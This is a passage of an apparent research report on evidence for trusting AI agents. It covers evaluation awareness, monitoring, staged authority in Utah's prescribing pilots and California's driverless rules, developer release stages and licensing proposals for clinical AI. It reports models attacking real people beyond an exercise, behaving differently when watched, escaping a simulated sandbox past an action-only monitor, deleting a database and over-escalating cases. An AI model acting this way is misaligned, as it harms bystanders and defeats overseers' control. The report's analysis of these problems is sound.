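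The same can happen to a test of conduct. If a developer trains a model on cases like those in the test, the failures may disappear because the model has become dependable or because it has only learned to handle that kind of case. In the two-type example, the second outcome moves an undependable agent from the bottom row of the table towards the top, where clean results are no evidence of dependability. A firm should therefore ask whether the developer trained on the test or on anything close to it.

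### Does good conduct carry over?

If alignment training reliably changed how a model behaves everywhere, the differences between tests and real work would matter less. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports some encouraging evidence from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

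In the same experiments, the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its score on that test improved, but its results in separate audits did not. Someone who saw only the test score could not have distinguished this narrow improvement from a broader one.

Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment on a particular method. But it comes from people at Anthropic who study the models closely and have no commercial reason to criticise the company's training.

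The two positions are compatible if some methods carry over and many don't. Kutasov's result and the July replays are harder to reconcile. In the first, learning to give good advice improved the model's own conduct, but in the replays Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the attack and attacked anyway. The type of task may explain the difference. The replays resumed a long, difficult technical task in which the authorised routes had already failed, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to such tasks than to direct questions. If so, a firm that wants an agent for long tasks should test the agent's conduct on long tasks, including some where the authorised route doesn't work.

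Kutasov and colleagues also measured how well training carries over from one artificial situation to another. Nobody can tell from tests alone whether it carries over to real use.

### More realistic tests

If a model couldn't tell a test from ordinary work, its conduct in the test would again be evidence of its conduct in use. Tests that the model only sometimes recognizes would also help. In the worst case described above, where an undependable model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, cutting the suspicion rate from 96% to 50% would reduce the number of clean tests the shop needs from about 790 to about 60.

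A firm has an advantage here over an outside evaluator because it can build tests from its own records. The shop could put a few staged customers into the agent's normal queue, with the same software, the same volume of dull requests and the same untidy wording, and have their refunds go to an account the shop controls. Afterwards, it could ask the agent what it thought the work was for, since the agent may have suspected a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified one 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

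Realistic tests can also put the public at risk. AISI's July test used the real internet, which is how real people became targets. AISI no longer makes internet access standard in these tests, and it ran its replays entirely in simulation. That protects the public, but GPT-6 Astra identified the simulation so often that the researchers excluded the model from their main comparison of answers and conduct.

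### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes detect a model's unwritten suspicion of being tested from its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that treating it as a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

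These scores are more useful to a decision-maker than a count of written suspicions, because they connect the model's awareness of being tested to its behaviour. But they don't show whether the model would have behaved worse without that awareness. To test this, researchers could weaken the internal activity that corresponds to "this is a test", run the same cases again and see whether misconduct rises. They would also have to weaken some unrelated activity for comparison, since any tampering can make a model behave oddly.

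Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Internal readings could also become unreliable, as Gemini's written reasoning did, if a developer trained a model to produce reassuring ones.

### Watching real use

Monitoring an agent at work avoids most of the guesswork about whether its conduct in tests predicts its conduct in use, because the customers and the money are real. Usually, another model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says this can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions, but that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

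Past logs can also supply evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring given the size of the sample, but much of the sample came from tests and training, so it is weaker evidence about how the models behave when working for customers.

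Developers also have to decide how much a monitor should rely on the agent's reasoning. In one of those incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably have raised no alarm, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. But a monitor that ignores the reasoning can also miss misconduct. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports an AISI experiment in which researchers asked models to escape a simulated sealed environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A firm could flag a case when either the actions or the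 reasoning look wrong, though this would produce more false alarms.

Written reasoning may also become less complete. In the same series of tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working and still solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

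AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. This matters little while the monitor stays in place, because the shop keeps getting the good behaviour it has seen. But six clean months with a monitor, like a record built up under human review, don't show how the agent would behave unobserved. Before removing the monitor, the shop would need a trial in which the agent had no reason to think anyone was watching.

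## Staged permission for prescribing, driving and model release

Staged permission gives an AI system more authority in steps, for example by removing a few checks at a time, and makes each step conditional on stated evidence. Utah runs such schemes for AI systems that prescribe medicines, and California runs one for driverless vehicles. Some AI developers also release their own models in stages. The evidence required ranges from a precise pass mark to a written argument.

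### Legion Health's pass marks

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Legion Health has such an agreement for an AI system that renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce, the system may not start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks.

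For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and Legion needs an agreement rate above 98%. For the next 1,000, physicians review each case after the prescription has been sent, and the required agreement rate rises to above 99%. After that, they review only a random sample each month.

An agreement rate above 98% in 250 cases allows at most four disagreements, because five would be exactly 98%. Four disagreements give a 95% upper limit of about 3.6%, so a pass doesn't show that the true disagreement rate is below 2%. If that rate is x and the cases are independent, the chance of passing the first stage is

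the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of C(250, k) × x^k × (1 − x)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 250. The second stage works the same way with 1,000 cases and at most nine disagreements.

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | almost none |

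About one in eight systems with a 3% disagreement rate would pass the first stage. The second stage would almost certainly stop them, but only after the prescriptions have gone out. At that rate, the tenth disagreement would come after about 330 requests on average. Legion could no longer pass at that point, so the state should end the stage then instead of waiting for the other 670 requests.

Restarting after a failure would weaken the test considerably, because a system with a 3% rate would have about an even chance of passing the first stage at least once in five attempts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter approach, in which missing a benchmark stops the advance instead of just delaying it.

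Monthly samples are even weaker evidence. If reviewers check 25 renewals a month and a software update raises the disagreement rate from 1% to 5%, they would still see no disagreements in 28% of months. After a major update, it would be safer to have physicians review every case again for a while.

### Doctronic's 99.2% and 91%

Utah's first prescribing pilot was broader, covering about 190 common drugs for conditions from asthma to high blood pressure. Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Under the original agreement, physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, then a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

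Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 496 of them (99.2%). Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors.

Agreement was lower in the pilot than in the 500-case comparison, which had four mismatches. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew over the first five months. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the 500-case result gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the mismatch rate, well below the pilot's 9%.

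The two figures measure different things. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while the pilot dealt with whether patients should stay on a long-term drug. The study's standard for a match may also have been loose, because the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. In the pilot, "agreement" meant that the physician considered the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. In the other 9% of cases, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

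The 9% is therefore not an error rate, but the 99.2% was still a poor guide to how the pilot would go. A regulator who used the 99.2% figure to set the level of human review would have expected physicians to query about one recommendation in 125, but they queried one in 11.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. This figure resembles pass@k (at least one success in several tries), because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had not accepted, which could raise the figure but not lower it. For a fair comparison, Doctronic would also have to send a sample of the approved renewals to a second physician.

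The AI recommended renewal for only 72% of requests. It escalated the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work. Physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Out of 100 requests, that gives roughly these numbers:

| AI's decision | First physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
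| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 9 |

If overcautious escalations count as disagreements, the agreement rate is 85%. The rate for the same five months is therefore 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on the definition. All three are below Legion's 98% threshold, which doesn't apply to Doctronic. The part of Doctronic's agreement that describes the phases lists physician agreement as a benchmark but gives no pass mark.

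A company can also raise its agreement rate by having the AI escalate every case that looks difficult. That is a safe way to start, and the state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system. But Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The 91% wouldn't apply to the tuned version, because it would decide cases that the current one leaves to physicians.

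The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review. The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare. If there were nine queries in 100 recommendations, for example, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

### A pass mark that doctors might fail

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that clinicians agree with Doctronic's recommendations as often as they agree with each other. If that rate is about 91%, a human doctor would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of passing Legion's first-stage test. Legion covers a narrower range of drugs, so physicians may agree more often about its cases, but if they don't, an honest reviewer would fail almost any system.

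A careless reviewer could pass a poor AI system. In the earlier example, reviewers missed most errors, so a system that was wrong 5% of the time had a recorded error rate of about 2%. It would pass the first stage more than 40% of the time. A very high pass mark therefore gives a company a reason to prefer reviewers who seldom object. The state could guard against this by having some physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

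Utah has a better standard. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells companies to publish how often the AI and its reviewers disagree, alongside a measured rate of disagreement between humans. The office also asks for a general description of the disputed cases, which matters because a request for one more blood test is much less serious than a missed drug interaction.

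### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended on 20 April that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new drug interactions and may adjust the dose. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians was similarly concerned about letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, and pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition.

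The state refused the next day. Its main reason, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), was that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That answers the claim that patients were in immediate danger. But the board's argument about clinical judgement applies mainly to the later phases, when prescriptions would go out before a physician reviewed them. The letter requires Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" before those phases begin, but doesn't specify what result would count.

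The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident after about three months. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Because a physician approved every renewal, the lack of serious incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

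The two sides have since set up a joint working group, and the state has made several changes related to the board's concerns. New proposals will go to outside evaluators as well as clinicians. Two drugs are no longer on Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

The test for moving to the second phase has also changed. Doctronic previously needed 250 filled prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs must now reach 250 separately. Suppose 10 of the original 250 were for blood thinners. Even if physicians had agreed with all 10, the upper limit on the disagreement rate for those drugs would have been about 26%. Under the new rule, Doctronic can no longer count easy renewals in other groups toward the total it needs for a group of dangerous drugs.

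Even 250 prescriptions may contain fewer than 250 independent cases. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI misses one patient's kidney disease, it could repeat the mistake with each of that patient's drugs.

### Agreement and patients' health

A physician who sees only what the AI has gathered can't correct for what it didn't gather. If a patient doesn't mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the physician may agree on a renewal that is wrong. This is a realistic worry, because Bean and colleagues found that people who consulted chatbots often left out important information. Agreement is a useful measure of whether the AI reasons as a physician would from the same facts, but it doesn't measure patients' health.

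The AI does check a national database of dispensed prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such a record can leave out:

- blood tests that show failing kidneys
- blood pressure readings that show a drug is now working too strongly
- a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant
- a hospital's decision to stop the drug

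A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that when a patient asks for more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure but the AI can't.

The memorandum's main counterargument is that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may issue an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. The pilot should therefore be compared with what happens to patients elsewhere, including those who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also concedes that the comparison is weakened because emergency doctors and pharmacists can see the patient, and because missing records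 matter most in long-term illness.

The office decided not to require access to full medical records because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and that Doctronic record why patients decline. It proposed stricter conditions for riskier drugs. For example, a patient on a blood thinner would have to answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician at about 90 days and have current lab results on file.

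None of this shows whether patients end up healthier. To find out, the state would have to compare people who used the AI with similar people who renewed in the usual way, for example on hospital admissions and days without medicine. Suppose 1% of patients normally suffer a serious problem in the months after a renewal, and the AI doubles that to 2%. A study would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The original plan for Doctronic's first two phases covered only 1,250 patients. Counting each group of drugs separately will probably raise the number of patients, but the counts are of prescriptions, and one patient may fill several. The office said in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

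That order is sensible, but the early decisions to widen authority are based only on agreement between physicians and the AI. The later phases should be large enough, and have a good enough comparison group, to detect problems that both miss.

In the same memorandum, the office objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals. A company that bears almost none of the cost of its failures will want to reduce human review too soon.

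### Expansion in October 2026

Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months. Its original term ended in October 2026. The office can grant up to two 12-month extensions, but neither is automatic.

Meanwhile, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, as Vaidya reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans. Neither had started by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

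The third company, Nolla Health, has gone further than Doctronic or Legion because its AI system issues initial prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne send photographs and answer questions, and the system selects a cream or gel from a list of approved treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its prescriptions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The state's own account describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians must approve every prescription.

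For this type of pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement over "hundreds of cases", with no missed hard stops, which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that must end the automated process. Over 300 cases, 95% would allow 15 disagreements, which puts the upper limit on the true disagreement rate at nearly 8%. The pass mark is lower for starting a treatment than for renewing one. The refund rule allows a higher failure rate here because a poor choice of acne cream usually does little harm.

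The zero-miss requirement covers the dangerous errors, but its strength depends on how many patients have a condition that should stop the process. If only 15 of 300 do, and the system catches them all, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 18%. The state could learn more by adding simulated patients who are pregnant or severely affected.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. Given Doctronic's experience, the state should wait for the pilot's own agreement rate. The state does require severe adverse events to be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and any such event immediately returns the system to full physician review.

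### California's test miles

California's staged scheme for self-driving vehicles requires a minimum number of test miles, whereas Utah's scheme measures agreement. A company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to put them into service. Under the April 2026 rules, it must complete 50,000 test miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also submit a safety case, which is a written argument that its system is safe enough.

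A company could cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours with the hypothetical fleet in Kalra and Paddock's calculations, which has 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Judging by the human crash rates behind Waymo's published comparison, little would normally go wrong over that distance.

| Crashes involving | Average human rate | Expected in 50,000 miles | Expected in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
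| Any injury | 1 per 265,000 miles | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| An airbag going off | 1 per 620,000 miles | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| A serious injury or death | 1 per 4.7 million miles | 0.01 | 0.1 |

These rates are for passenger cars on city streets, so the last column is only a rough guide to trucks. A car that caused injury crashes five times as often as the average human driver would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. That distance is also a tiny fraction of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths.

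The required miles can expose common faults. A car that brakes for shadows or misjudges left turns would probably do so many times in 50,000 miles. If a car needs no rescue from its safety driver over that distance, the upper limit on the rate of such rescues is about one per 17,000 miles. The higher mileage required for heavy vehicles allows a limit ten times lower, which makes sense if their crashes do about ten times as much damage.

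But mileage measures only how much a vehicle has driven. Regulators also need to know where it drove and what happened. Fifty thousand miles on wide, dry suburban roads might include no construction closures, and Waymo later lost its freeway permission in California because of failures at closures. In the first phase, the safety driver may also have prevented the most informative crashes, so the company should work out what the car would have done if nobody had intervened.

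### What the safety case must carry

The safety case has to supply almost all the evidence about events too rare to appear in the test miles, such as fatal crashes. Suppose the safety case leaves a regulator 90% sure that a car is as safe as a human driver, with a 10% chance of a fault that makes injury crashes ten times as common. If the car then completes 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the regulator can be about 98% sure. But if the possible fault is one that causes a fatal crash every 5 million miles, the regulator is still only 90% sure after the same 50,000 miles.

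For those faults, a company can use simulations, staged emergencies on closed tracks, and records from other states. Each kind of evidence needs its own justification. A million simulated encounters with a fire engine prove little if the simulated siren doesn't behave like a real one. Littlewood and Strigini raised this doubt about long simulated tests. A good safety case should also include the number of road closures, emergency scenes and school buses the vehicles have encountered.

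A self-driving car company should explain why its evidence will still apply after a software update, and how much its cars depend on remote staff. If the staff answered within five seconds in tests with 20 cars, the company has to show that they will do so with 2,000.

A safety case is harder to assess than an agreement rate. The company writes it, chooses what to include and has a strong interest in a favourable reading, so reviewers need some independence from the company and enough time and expertise to look for missing hazards. Regulators may also be reluctant to reject a long technical document when they can't point to a specific number that failed. But a properly examined safety case could show much more than the mileage requirement, which is easy to enforce but shows little by itself.

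The rules also let the state restrict or revoke a company's permission. Partial restrictions are valuable because a regulator that can only shut down a whole service may delay acting on a fault in one part of it. The November ban on Waymo's freeway driving left its street service running, so the company lost authority only where the evidence against it was strongest.

### How developers release their own models

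AI developers use stages too, but they set the conditions themselves. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases for its models, so the evidence for each step is closer to California's written argument than to Legion's pass mark.

The change came after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, and it now runs frontier training with no live internet access. A model can do damage before any customer or employee has used it, so the main question at the research stage is whether the developer can contain the model and stop it. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, and says that a central system can halt a job's output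 within 35 seconds of an order. That might be fast enough to stop a model that has begun a slow search for a way out, but it would have been too slow to save the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted in about nine seconds.

Employees give a model real work, so their use provides evidence that isolated tests can't. They can also quickly report unwanted actions to the people who built it. But employees are few, expert and mostly well-intentioned, so a clean record among them is weak evidence of what will happen when fraudsters have access. A safety case for public release needs separate evidence on misuse, such as results from people paid to try to break the safeguards.

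In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because a leap in the model's hacking ability raised concerns about misuse. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to secure their own software. In this case, a higher capability score was a reason to withhold access. The restriction also gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

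In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model was still reasonable, because the company could lift the restriction later but could not undo any attacks made with the model.

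On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. The case for release therefore depended on the safeguards detecting dangerous requests, not on the new model being less capable, and Anthropic needed evidence of how often they fail against people who try repeatedly. If they missed 1% of dangerous requests, independently each time, someone who tried 100 variations would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A developer can reduce that risk by suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts.

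Safeguards against misuse also don't show how a model will behave on a legitimate task. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside its exercise a month after the release, so Anthropic could not have used that result in June. Developers' release stages would be stronger if such evidence automatically reopened the decision, as a severe adverse event does in Utah's newest pilots. A developer can return its own service to an earlier stage. But it can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download, so the evidence for publishing them has to be complete beforehand.

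## Proposals for licensing and renewing an AI system's authority

Utah's prescribing pilots run under temporary agreements with individual companies. Doctors, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed permanent systems for granting such authority and taking it back. Many copy medicine's long-standing practice of widening people's authority one task at a time.

### Hospital privileges

A licensed doctor still needs a hospital's permission, called a privilege, to perform a particular procedure there. Under the rules described in *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, from the Joint Commission, a US body that accredits hospitals, an accredited hospital must closely review a doctor's work for a period after granting any new privilege. This applies regardless of certification, experience or reputation, even to a surgeon who has worked at the hospital for 20 years and wants to add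 one operation. The review begins when the hospital grants the privilege, so the doctor treats patients while the hospital gathers the evidence.

The hospital must decide beforehand what criteria it will use, how it will monitor the doctor and for how long. Mitchell (2023), a health-care lawyer, lists chart review and direct observation among the methods. Hospitals may also look at infection rates, complaints and colleagues' opinions. Under Trinity Health's *Focused Practice Professional Evaluation* (2024), the review covers the first services a doctor performs in the hospital and takes three to six months. If a doctor has few local cases, the hospital may add results from elsewhere but may not substitute them for its own. A shop that followed the same rule would review an AI agent's first refunds even if the agent had a perfect record at another shop.

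Review then continues at longer intervals. Stanford Health Care examines each practitioner's results every eight months and uses them in deciding whether to maintain, modify or revoke privileges. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, accredited hospitals must do this more than once a year, and again when they reappoint a doctor every two to three years.

Some hospitals fail to set up continuing review, collect the data or use them. These failures were among the most common faults inspectors found in the oversight of medical staff in 2025 (Joint Commission, 2026). *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* describes a survey of about 120 physicians, of whom 62.3% said that hospitals applied focused review inconsistently and 57% reported avoiding complex cases. Doctors with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but a review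 that counts bad outcomes without allowing for difficulty does give people a reason to turn hard cases away. An AI company can also avoid hard cases by having its system escalate them.

### Entrustable tasks

Medical training applies the same idea to individual tasks. An entrustable professional activity is a piece of clinical work, such as taking a history or sedating a patient, that supervisors can hand over once they trust a trainee with it. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* distinguishes these activities, which describe the work, from competencies, which describe the learner. One activity usually needs several competencies, so teachers draw up a grid of those a trainee must demonstrate before taking on each activity. A firm could make a similar grid for an AI agent. Issuing refunds without supervision might require accurate reading of the policy, restraint about spending and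 good judgment about when to ask.

Supervisors make many of these decisions on the spot. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student about to question a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might sit in, or might trust the student and judge the interview from the student's report. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the supervisor might want to be in the room. The student's ability is the same in both cases, but a missed detail could do much more harm in the second.

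Formal decisions need more evidence. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* compares them to a licence for a single activity, which a team typically grants based on many observations. In *Procedural sedation competencies*, a panel of 14 experts agreed unanimously that a trainee should complete a formal course and show the necessary performance on every relevant activity, and that the institution should review the privilege periodically. Renewal would depend partly on how much sedation the person had recently done, because people lose skill without practice. An AI model doesn't lose skill this way, but it still needs renewal because the evidence about it goes out of date when the model or the work changes.

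Supervisors also consider character, which in *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, on the training of medical physicists, includes whether a trainee reports results honestly, admits mistakes and knows when to seek help. Much of this judgment is based on impression. *It does not have to be either or!* notes that supervisors usually decide without comprehensive structured observation or objective measurements.

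The same qualities matter in an agent, and a firm can measure them. It can count false reports of finished work, check whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong, and record whether it asks before or after exceeding its authority. Supervisors' impressions are a worse substitute for these measurements with agents than with trainees, because supervisors have known many trainees and were once trainees themselves. Jones and colleagues found that people who talked to a chatbot that was always wrong kept trusting it unless someone told them the right answers.

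### Two proposals for licensing clinical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device, and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. A language model can do many tasks, and different companies may build, adapt and extend it. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that licensing would suit such systems better than device regulation. A table published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how the licence would work.

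Under the proposal, an AI system would first take a national examination for each competency its developer claims. It would then work under supervision at accredited centres in an AI "residency". The licence would specify the system's functions, its patients and how much supervision each function needs. A hospital could grant narrower local privileges and revoke them if results fell below its thresholds. The system would take updated tests every year, and its clinical results would go to a licensing board. The board could put the system on probation, demand a fix, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it would list disciplined models in a public database.

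Liability would change with autonomy. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions and restricted licences, while developers would be liable for lower-risk functions that the system performs more independently. This gives developers a reason not to seek independence for a system too early, because they would become liable for its errors. The arrangement is less fair to a supervisor who can't realistically check the system's work. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* therefore proposes basing liability on how far a system operates without meaningful human review, so that having a nominal reviewer would not protect the developer from liability.

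Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026 for AI systems that work without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The system would have to match or beat the median recent human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialist exams. Clinicians there would then review its work on a set number of patients. If it did well, it might get a licence to take histories and recommend next steps at that clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after one or two years.

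The examination would probably exclude few current models, and a high score is weak evidence of how well a system gets information out of patients. Most of the useful evidence would come from the supervised cases. Bergman calls local testing "nonnegotiable" and cites a sepsis-prediction model whose good performance, as reported by its vendor, didn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Hospitals apply the same principle when they require a new surgeon's local cases to be reviewed.

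Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind every state. Their complaint about the present arrangement is understandable, since by May 2026 at least 47 states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI (Penn LDI, 2026). *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a third, similar proposal, from Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal. Patel works on health regulation at Google, which would presumably apply for such licences.

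### Objections to licensing

*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial in the same issue as Bressman's article, welcomes the idea as more flexible than current regulation but raises three problems. First, somebody would have to assess a model's specific potential for harm before the model reached patients, so some central regulation would probably still be needed. Second, nobody has settled who is responsible for the treatment an AI system chooses, or who pays for its errors. Third, medical boards know how to judge doctors but may not be able to build the same expertise in AI.

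Their first point is stronger than the analogy with doctors makes it look, because every copy of a model shares its faults. A board that waits for complaints, as medical boards mostly do, would discover a dangerous fault only after it had harmed far more patients than one doctor could see. The number of patients a new system may treat should therefore increase as evidence accumulates, even after the system is licensed.

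The consumer group Public Citizen rejects the premise. It wants every diagnosis and prescription to remain attributable to a licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances. It also wants boards to require records of when clinicians overrule the AI, which would be valuable under any scheme. But some health-care experts now doubt that a clinician's review always helps. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a *JAMA* article arguing that AI alone could give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. The head of the American Medical Association replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

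### The case for faster grants

The Cicero Institute, a think tank, wrote *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) as a model bill for US states. Its main argument is that patients who can't see a doctor are already being harmed, and that a regulator prolongs the harm by delaying a good system. ALEC, a group that circulates model laws to state legislators, published the same bill as the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

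The state would have 30 days to decide whether an application was complete and another 90 to grant or refuse a licence, with 30 more if the research needed ethical review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days, if it swore that it met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. A normal provisional licence would last at least two years unless the company could clearly show that it had met the benchmarks sooner. During that time the state could cap the number of patients or have physicians review a set number of cases. To get a full licence, the system would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty.

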